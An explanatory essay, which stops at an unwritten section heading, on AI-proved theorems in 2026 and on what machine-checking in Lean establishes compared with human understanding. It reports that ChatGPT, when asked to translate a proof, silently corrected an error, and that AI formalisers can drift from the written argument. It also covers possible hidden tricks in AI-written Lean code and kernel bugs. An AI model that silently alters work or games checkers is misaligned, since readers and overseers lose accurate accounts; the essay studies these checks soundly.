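# What a theorem is worth when an AI has proved it and no mathematician can explain the proof

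## What did mathematicians say in November 2026, and what question does it raise?

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved, and a proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted definitions to the statement. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot prove. In the past, whoever proved a conjecture could usually also explain to colleagues how the proof worked. During 2026, AI systems settled many conjectures, including a few of the best known in mathematics, and in some cases nobody could explain the proof when it came out.

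In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published one of these proofs, for the rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. The result simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, by letting him drop some awkward technical details. Michael Peel reported Kim's case in the Financial Times in late November; ИноСМИ's *Крик души ученых* (2026) is a Russian translation of the article. Kim told Peel that, mathematically, he was glad to see the problem solved. But he did not know whether anyone had fully understood the proof, and he thought this left people in his field in a rather strange position. Peel added that the result was still unconfirmed and that OpenAI had given no accessible account of why it holds.

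### The conjecture that Kim needed

The Hodge conjecture is about algebraic varieties, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. The equation x² + y² = 1 defines a circle, for example, and several equations in many unknowns can define shapes of higher dimension. Topologists study the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. They list its holes of each dimension and record them as "cohomology classes". Algebraists look for smaller varieties inside the shape, such as the curves that appear on a surface when one adds another equation. Each smaller variety corresponds to a cohomology class, and all the classes that arise this way share a certain symmetry. Classes with that symmetry are called Hodge classes. The conjecture is that, conversely, every Hodge class is a sum of classes of smaller varieties, with fractions allowed as coefficients. The word "rational" in the name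 refers to these fractions.

An abelian variety is a variety whose points can be added together, much like numbers. The simplest examples are elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Over the complex numbers, an elliptic curve has the shape of a doughnut's surface, and abelian varieties of higher dimension are higher-dimensional doughnuts. "CM" stands for complex multiplication and means that the variety has unusually many symmetries. For example, the equation y² = x³ − x still holds if we replace x by −x and y by iy, where i is the square root of −1.

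OpenAI's theorem is therefore only a special case of the Hodge conjecture, but not an easy one. CM abelian varieties are where the obvious strategy first failed, as Cao's history, *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, explains. Solomon Lefschetz had proved that the simplest Hodge classes all come from divisors, the smaller varieties with one dimension fewer than the whole. If every other Hodge class could be built by multiplying these, the conjecture would follow, and in the 1960s David Mumford and John Tate tried to prove it this way. Mumford then found a four-dimensional abelian variety of CM type with Hodge classes that are not combinations of products of divisors. When Tate told André Weil about it in 1965, Weil quickly saw that it belonged to a whole family of such examples.

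### How a proof can exist that nobody understands

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave Fortune (2026) a small example of what people usually get from a proof. If somebody tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because two odd numbers cannot multiply to an even one. The proof takes three lines. An odd number is one more than an even number, so any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their product is 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1, which equals 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, and this is also one more than an even number. A reader who has followed the algebra knows that the statement holds for all of the infinitely many pairs of odd numbers, and knows why. Buzzard describes understanding as getting a thing to "fit in your brain". Somebody who has the idea can work the result out again without looking it up.

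Even this proof leaves things out, such as why brackets can be multiplied out and what a whole number is. A formal proof spells out everything in a logical language so explicit that a program can check every step. Most of the formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Lean applies fixed rules to each step and accepts or rejects it. The length of the proof affects only how much time and memory the check takes.

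A successful machine check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions as entered. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. A result that passes both checks is a certified theorem, and neither check requires a person to follow the argument. An intelligible proof is one that mathematicians can follow, explain to one another and reuse. A theorem can have a formal proof for years before anyone finds an intelligible one.

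### The Riemann hypothesis and the other voices in the report

The result most people discussed in November was the Riemann hypothesis (RH). It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all these points lie on a single vertical line, apart from a "trivial" set that mathematicians understand completely.

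On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the announcement also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH). GRH extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each term is four more than the last. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) guesses that this is more than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

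Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College who supervises Kim, told Peel that the RH proof was in many ways a victory for human mathematics, since it rests on structures that people had built. She wanted mathematicians to celebrate it, and she also wanted people to understand mathematics and keep control of where it goes next. She uses AI modestly, checking proofs and getting standard technical results with a free OpenAI model for researchers, and regards the mathematics itself as her job. *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* (Мамров, 2026), which summarises the same article, reports that she also said mathematicians need to know why as well as what, and that their work was never only proving results, because they also build structures and try to understand them. It also reports her worry that the growing influence of AI companies on scientific institutions would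 make the field more unequal.

Alpöge acknowledged that the answer had arrived without an explanation. In Мамров's summary, he calls it an odd feature of the present that answers so often come before explanations. He was also frank about his own part, writing in his announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford and its professor for the public understanding of science, was the most cheerful of the four. At an event in London that week, he said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for forty years, and that he now realised he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

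Nobody quoted in ИноСМИ's translation thinks the new theorems are worthless. Du Sautoy was delighted to have any answer, while Caraiani wanted the reason as well as the answer. Kim's case is the most instructive because he had a practical use for the answer and was both pleased and uneasy.

### What came out in 2026, and when

Kim's theorem was part of a large release. On 6 October OpenAI put 722 papers by an unreleased model into a public repository. The papers cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Some headlines mistook the number of papers for the number of problems. For example, *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, has 722 problems in its title but 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems in its text.

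*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release in its first days. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which made headway on roughly one in eleven. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a computer might find by brute-force search. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average.

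The quality was uneven. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, and 14 more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) found "some tremendous ideas" in papers that he called "atrociously written", and noted that some of the papers were wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI seems to have accepted the point, since it promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

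The release falls in the middle of a crowded year:

- May: OpenAI shared an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The question was 80 years old, and by the company's account, which Human Progress reprints, the disproof had already inspired further work by the summer.
- July: Alpöge and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can reverse a polynomial map.
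- About 1 August: OpenAI published ten results on problems that, as Willison (2026) quotes the company in *1st August 2026*, had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade.
- September: OpenAI released a solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000.
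- 6 October: OpenAI released the 722 papers, which include a partial result towards RH as well as the theorem that Kim uses.
- 20 November: Alpöge announced the proof of RH and GRH. On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result.
- 23 November: Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem in computer science.
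- 4 December: OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, about spheres in four dimensions, as Woit (2026) records in *The Singularity*.

### Checked is one thing, understood is another

The first public quarrel over RH was about whether Alpöge should have released the proof at all. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to put out a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed. Writing as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, he replied that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only together with its author's understanding, whereas "now they are clearly two quite different things". He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an immense library and takes it off the shelf, so that everyone can try to read it. (He later accepted a reader's objection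 that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit.)

Calegari is right to separate checking a proof from understanding it. When people did all the checking, they did it by reading, and a reader who had got through every step had usually picked up much of the idea. Once a program does the checking, four situations are possible, and mathematics now has examples of each.

| | Mathematicians can explain the proof | Nobody can yet explain the proof |
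|---|---|---|
| **A computer has checked it** | Elliptic curves of record rank, 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis, 2026 |
| **No computer has checked it** | Fermat's Last Theorem, as of 1995 | The Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, as reported in late November 2026 |

The record elliptic curves are the easy case, because mathematicians can check the results and understand the method behind them. The rank of an elliptic curve is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the points on it whose coordinates are fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the record stood at 29 until August, when Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31; other searchers, many of them using AI, have since reached 32. To prove that a curve has rank at least 31, one can list 31 points and have a computer confirm that they lie on the curve and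 are independent. This check is a calculation and needs no formal proof in Lean. All the new records use a technique from Noam Elkies, who discovered in 2006 that one can find high-rank curves by slicing certain surfaces in the right way. Nobody knows whether the rank can grow without limit, but the records do not depend on the answer.

When Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, specialists had read the argument and could explain it to others, but no computer had checked it. Most mathematics has always been in this state. Readers had already found a serious gap in the version Wiles announced in 1993, which he then closed with Richard Taylor. But people can understand an argument well and still be wrong about a detail. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete,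 rely on what the community already knows, and fairly often contain small mistakes.

RH is the reverse: it is now a certified theorem, but it has no explanation. On 21 November independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had accepted the proof, though Peel's later article still described it as under review. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him as calling an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett repeats Buzzard's summary that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

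Kim's theorem had neither kind of support when Peel wrote. OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of its October results and promised more as it obtained them, so one for Kim's theorem may well follow. That would settle only half of what troubled Kim, because he would know that the theorem he relies on is true but still be unable to say why. Everyone who uses RH is already in that position. The proof of RH lacks very little if mathematicians want proofs only to be sure of what is true. But Persiflage said when it appeared that work on RH could now begin, and had good reason to if mathematicians want proofs in order to understand, since the important part has then yet to happen.

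## What does a machine check of a proof establish?

The Riemann hypothesis became a certified theorem about a day after Alpöge announced the proof. The people who certified it did not have to follow the argument, because they relied on programs that can check whether a step is valid without information about its purpose. Preparing a proof for such a program used to be very slow. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to formalise, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

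### How Lean checks a proof

Every system of formal proof has axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for getting from old statements to new ones. One rule lets us conclude B from A and "if A then B". A program can apply this rule by comparing symbols, without any information about what A and B mean.

Lean does this with type theory, in which every object has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the proof object and compares it with the statement. Ordinary programming languages do something similar when they reject a program that multiplies a number by a word.

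Most mathematicians learned to treat set theory as the foundation of their subject, and may wonder whether type theory proves the same things. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a close variant of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs some extra axioms about very large infinite sets, but set theorists know these axioms well.

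Rather than write long proof objects by hand, people and AI systems write short commands, such as "use induction here" or "simplify this", and Lean expands them into the full object. The software that expands them is large and sometimes has bugs, but the kernel checks its output and should reject it if it is wrong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the kernel as the small trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built. A reader therefore need not trust the author, who may be careless, dishonest or a language model, because the proof object has to pass the same test regardless of who wrote it.

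A proof can also cite theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Hales counts nearly 300,000 of them in Mathlib, along with more than 100,000 definitions.

### A small proof, step by step

Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and the operation of adding one. It then defines addition by two rules:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

The first rule covers adding 0 on the right. It does not cover adding 0 on the left, so the statement 0 + n = n needs a proof. Here is one in Lean:

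```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The top line gives the theorem's name and statement, and the rest is a proof by induction. To prove something for all natural numbers by induction, we prove it for 0 and then show that if it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1.

The line that begins with `zero` proves the case 0 + 0 = 0. The word `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. The kernel uses the first rule of addition to compute 0 + 0 and gets 0, which matches the right side.

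The line that begins with `succ` handles k + 1. Here `ih` is the induction hypothesis that 0 + k = k. The rest of the line adds one to both sides, which gives (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, but we need 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The kernel applies the second rule of addition to the left side of the second equation, turns it into (0 + k) + 1, and finds that the two equations match. It also confirms that these two cases are the ones the induction principle requires.

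If the author had written only `ih` on the last line, Lean would have rejected the proof, because `ih` proves 0 + k = k and the goal was 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The author could also have written `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file containing `sorry`, but it gives a warning and treats the gap as an extra axiom. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list for 0 + n = n is empty. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses some of three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls benign. One lets us choose an element from any collection that is not empty, another lets us treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third lets us treat objects as equal once we have grouped them as equivalent.

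### Did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis pass?

Alpöge's release consisted of 175,187 files of this kind of code. In principle the kernel treats them just like the four lines above, but so much code can go wrong in more ways. Eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena blog, Buzzard had listed the main ones as four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the formal statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

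He was writing about OpenAI's October papers, and nobody had yet gone through the questions for many of them. Volunteers did so at once for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers the four questions in order. On the same day Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own check, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

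**Does the code compile?** Compiling means that Lean reads all the files, expands the commands and sends the results to the kernel. Large proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and all had obtained the same raw proof file. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files on his university's servers. He used Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, whose model had helped to find the proof, but he also published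 the scripts, so anyone concerned about that connection can repeat the run without Claude Code.

**Does the code prove that statement?** In 17 million lines, an author could easily hide a trick, such as redefining a symbol so that a line which seems to state the Riemann hypothesis states something easier. The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a program called comparator. Somebody trustworthy first writes a short file that contains only the statement. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote such a file using only Mathlib, and both comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that the statements matched. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so they don't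 rely on `sorry` or any other hidden assumption.

**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** This had happened four months before. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that was wrong, but Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check some of the parameters when it processed a certain complicated kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready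 an hour after the bug was reported.

People drew opposite lessons from this. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare won't start either. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs in two different programs. The developers of nanoda had already fixed its bug, and the disproof passed only an outdated copy. An up-to-date copy would have caught the error, so the episode supports independent checkers more than Paulson allows.

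By November the defences were stronger. Joachim Breitner had supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, together with a formal proof that whatever it accepts makes sense in ordinary set theory. According to the joint statement, con-leche and its translation into another language, con-ron, therefore cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026) qualifies this in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, pointing out that the compiler used to build con-leche might have bugs. Con-ron is meant to guard against this, since it uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound.

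The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers by outside programmers. Rubinstein also ran nanoda, which checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) that the results depend on and found no errors. A false proof would have to get past all these programs, which different people wrote in different languages. Human referees have surely never checked a proof of this length so thoroughly. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. The main remaining assumption is that set theory is consistent, which nearly all of mathematics also assumes.

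### Is it really the Riemann hypothesis?

The Lean Language Reference makes clear that Lean cannot settle Buzzard's question about the statement. A program can compare two formal statements, but it cannot compare a formal statement with what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis", because that meaning is in their heads and textbooks.

Buzzard gives an example of a mistake that is easy to miss. Suppose we write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ, for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Nobody could then prove it, though. A mistake that left the statement true and easy to prove would be worse, because someone could prove it without proving the intended theorem.

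Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge announced his proof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the project behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It concerns an arbitrary complex number s, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a page on a small independent website, goes through it clause by clause:

| Clause in Lean | Meaning | Reason for the clause |
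|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function | The hypothesis is about zeros |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | These are the trivial zeros, which are not on the line |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | The zeta function has no value at 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is ½ | This is the conclusion: s lies on Riemann's line |

Loeffler's first version of the statement had no clause about 1. Near 1 the zeta function grows without limit, so mathematicians leave its value there undefined. In Lean, a function needs a value at every point, and the construction in Mathlib happens to give zeta a value of about −0.977 at 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a trivial reason. The value is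 not 0, so the clause turns out to make no difference, but it took people who knew the subject to see that the question arose.

The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and a mistake there would matter just as much. There is good evidence that the definition is correct. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and Mathlib contains a proof that zeta vanishes at the negative even numbers. A faulty definition would probably have made results like these difficult or impossible to prove.

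The generalised hypothesis has had less scrutiny. The joint statement certifies only RH, for which Mathlib supplied the wording. For GRH, Alpöge's release has its own formal statements about Dirichlet L-functions. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so these statements would have been false with "at least 0" in place of "more than 0". Rubinstein's check explains why each statement has the intended meaning. All the statements together take up only about twenty lines, so any number theorist who knows some Lean can judge for themselves.

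Other theorems are much worse in this respect. Buzzard mentions a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet have the definitions. A formal version of the theorem that Kim relies on would presumably need many of the same definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. This evidence is indirect, but it counts, because a wrong definition would most likely have made the statement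 false.

Buzzard found a simpler mismatch in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of the roughly 290 results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, which had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never said the code proved the main theorems. It had only published some Lean code to go with each paper.

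### Does the check cover the written proof?

Even when the formal statement is right, a reader can infer too much from the check. In September OpenAI published a paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which proves that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to a "blowup", where the solution stops being smooth after a finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a second model then took 17 hours to write a formal proof. The formal proof is about 230,000 lines of Lean. A reader might naturally assume that the Lean code translates the paper, and conclude that the paper's argument must be correct.

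Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a proof can be wrong even when an AI's translation of it into Lean is valid. Their first example uses school algebra. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it factors as (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a proof of this fact with the square on the wrong factor and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof.

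They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found passages that do not match. Lemma 8.6 in the paper is about undoing a differentiation, which can make a function rougher, so controlling the first m derivatives of the result requires controlling more than m derivatives of the original function. According to the paper, m + 4 are enough. The closest theorem in the Lean code assumes control of m + 5, so it proves less. Both proofs break the function into waves and add up a bound for each. The bounds shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in Lean. Since the frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, any power above 2 gives a finite total, so the paper's version of this step looks fine too, although Lean did not check that version.

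A deeper difference is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term that involves the difference between the solutions' pressures. The Lean code's bound contains an extra quantity, which measures how steeply the difference between the velocities changes, and the paper's bound does not obviously follow from the Lean bound. The paper cites a published theorem about a family of operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof argues less directly and needs only an easier case of that theorem.

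Bastounis and colleagues do not call OpenAI's written proof wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports their objection as being about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but their examples concern steps inside the proof. One could defend OpenAI by noting that it described the code as formalising the "results" in its papers and never promised to follow the written argument line by line. That is a fair answer to a charge of misdescription. But anyone who gives it accepts the main point, that the code may not follow the written argument, and a reader who wants to learn from the paper cares about that argument.

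The mismatch arises because an AI system that turns a written proof into Lean usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the original. If the original contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that no general method can do the translation faithfully. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem (predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it concerns a method that would work for every possible text. Specialists can still compare one paper with one body of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though they found the work slow and delicate.

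But they go too far when they suggest that a Lean check may offer no confidence at all in the written argument. If the Lean code proves a lemma exactly as the paper states it, the lemma is true, even if the paper's proof is faulty. An error in the proof of a true lemma is usually easier to repair than a false lemma on which everything else depends. Readers who want to rely on the paper can therefore look up which of its lemmas appear unchanged in the code and scrutinize only the others.

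People make this kind of mistake too, and on much smaller projects. The people behind the website that dissected the statement of the Riemann hypothesis applied Buzzard's questions to their own work, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the results. Six kernels had each accepted all 26 Lean files behind the site's articles, but thirteen sentences in the articles claimed more than the files proved.

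The problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis in November, because there was no written proof to compare with the code, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. It will arise whenever somebody writes an explanation of the proof. Rubinstein's early draft of a guide, for example, explicitly takes thirteen hypotheses as given. The theorem is certified, but a reader who wants to know whether such a guide explains it correctly will have to check the guide by reading it.

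## What does it mean to understand a proof?

Certification has settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians who remain dissatisfied usually say they want to understand the proof, which can mean several things. An old domino puzzle is simple enough to show how these meanings differ.

### Two proofs about a chessboard

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right total area, but no arrangement of them covers the board.

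One way to prove this is to try every arrangement. A program goes through the board row by row until it finds an empty square. A domino on that square must extend right or down, so the program has at most two options. It picks one and moves on to the next empty square, until it reaches a square with no room for a domino. Then it goes back to the last choice with an untried option and tries that. The number of choices is finite, so the search ends, and it finds no arrangement that works. If the program has no bugs, this is a complete proof. But the record of the search is a long list of failed attempts, with no common reason for why they fail.

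Another proof uses the colours. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one square of each. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, so they cannot cover this board.

The colouring argument proves more than a reliable search does, though it is no more certain. It uses only the fact that the missing squares have the same colour, so it works for any two squares of the same colour. It also works on a 100 by 100 board, where the search would have to start again and would never finish in practice.

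The colouring argument also suggests what to ask next. If the missing squares have different colours, the counts match and the argument no longer rules out a covering, so we can ask whether the dominoes then always fit. Ralph Gomory found a short proof that they do. It uses a closed path that visits each of the 64 squares once, moving from neighbour to neighbour, so that the colours alternate along it. Removing a dark square and a light square cuts the path into stretches with an even number of squares, and we can lay dominoes end to end along each stretch.

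### Following, adapting and explaining

The least a reader can do with the colouring argument is follow each step: opposite corners have the same colour, neighbouring squares have different colours, and 31 is not 30. Lean checks steps in this way for any formal proof. A person can also follow every step and still not know why a question about dominoes involves colours. Someone who sees the plan knows that the colours are there to mark two kinds of square that every domino covers in equal numbers, so that the argument can then show that the board has unequal numbers of them.

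A reader should also know which hypotheses matter and where the argument stops working. Suppose we remove four squares: the two neighbours of a dark corner, which are both light, and two dark squares elsewhere. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but the corner has no neighbour left, so dominoes still can't cover the board. Somebody who thought that equal numbers were enough would have misunderstood the argument, even if they could recite it.

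Adapting the method is harder. If we remove a single corner, can 21 straight pieces, each three squares long, cover the other 63 squares? Two colours don't help here, so we colour the diagonals red, white and blue in rotation, starting from the missing corner. Each piece then covers one square of each colour, so 21 pieces need 21 squares of each. The full board has 21 red squares, 22 white and 21 blue. Removing the red corner leaves only 20 red squares, so the pieces cannot fit. A reader who had only checked the domino proof line by line would probably not think of using three colours.

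Mathematicians have already understood at least one AI proof well enough to adapt it in this way. On a panel recorded for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a week after an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, people used its techniques to settle a different question, the sum-product problem.

Explaining a proof to someone else is a further skill, and success depends on the listener. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston recalls presenting a long proof at a summer workshop in 1980. He could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture to begin following them. The reverse was true of other parts.

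### Thurston's answer

Thurston's essay is the classic statement of the view that understanding is what mathematicians produce. He thinks "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" is a bad question to start from, because it assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He asks instead how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He says people new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for the list. He thinks a collection of theorems can disappoint in the same way.

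Thurston's main example is the derivative. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent line, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or as what the curve looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. Thurston remembers absorbing each of these as something new, then working to reconcile it with the others. The differences between them start to disappear once one writes them as formal definitions. A formal proof in Lean needs only one definition of the derivative, and it can be correct without any of these ways of thinking about it.

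Thurston also recalls that early in his career he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a dense style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, although plenty of good questions remained. He had supposed that his colleagues wanted answers, but came to think that they wanted personal understanding more, and also credit for theorems of their own. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't separate the desire for understanding from the desire for credit. Still, OpenAI's 722 papers in October 2026 also supplied hard-to-read answers, on a much larger scale.

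Mathematicians often quote the essay without its background. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that Thurston was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics in a paper that used his geometrization theorem, whose proof he never published in full, as one of its examples. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his essay but complained that it steered away from their main concerns, honesty about what a publication has proved and a reliable written record. A Lean proof with a correct statement meets both demands about as well as anything could. It need not give readers any of what Thurston was asking for, so the two sides wanted different things.

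In 1994 Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", because human checking worked well enough. They are now within reach. Even then, he expected the effort to formalise mathematics to help simplify and clarify it.

### Is the explanation in the proof or in the reader?

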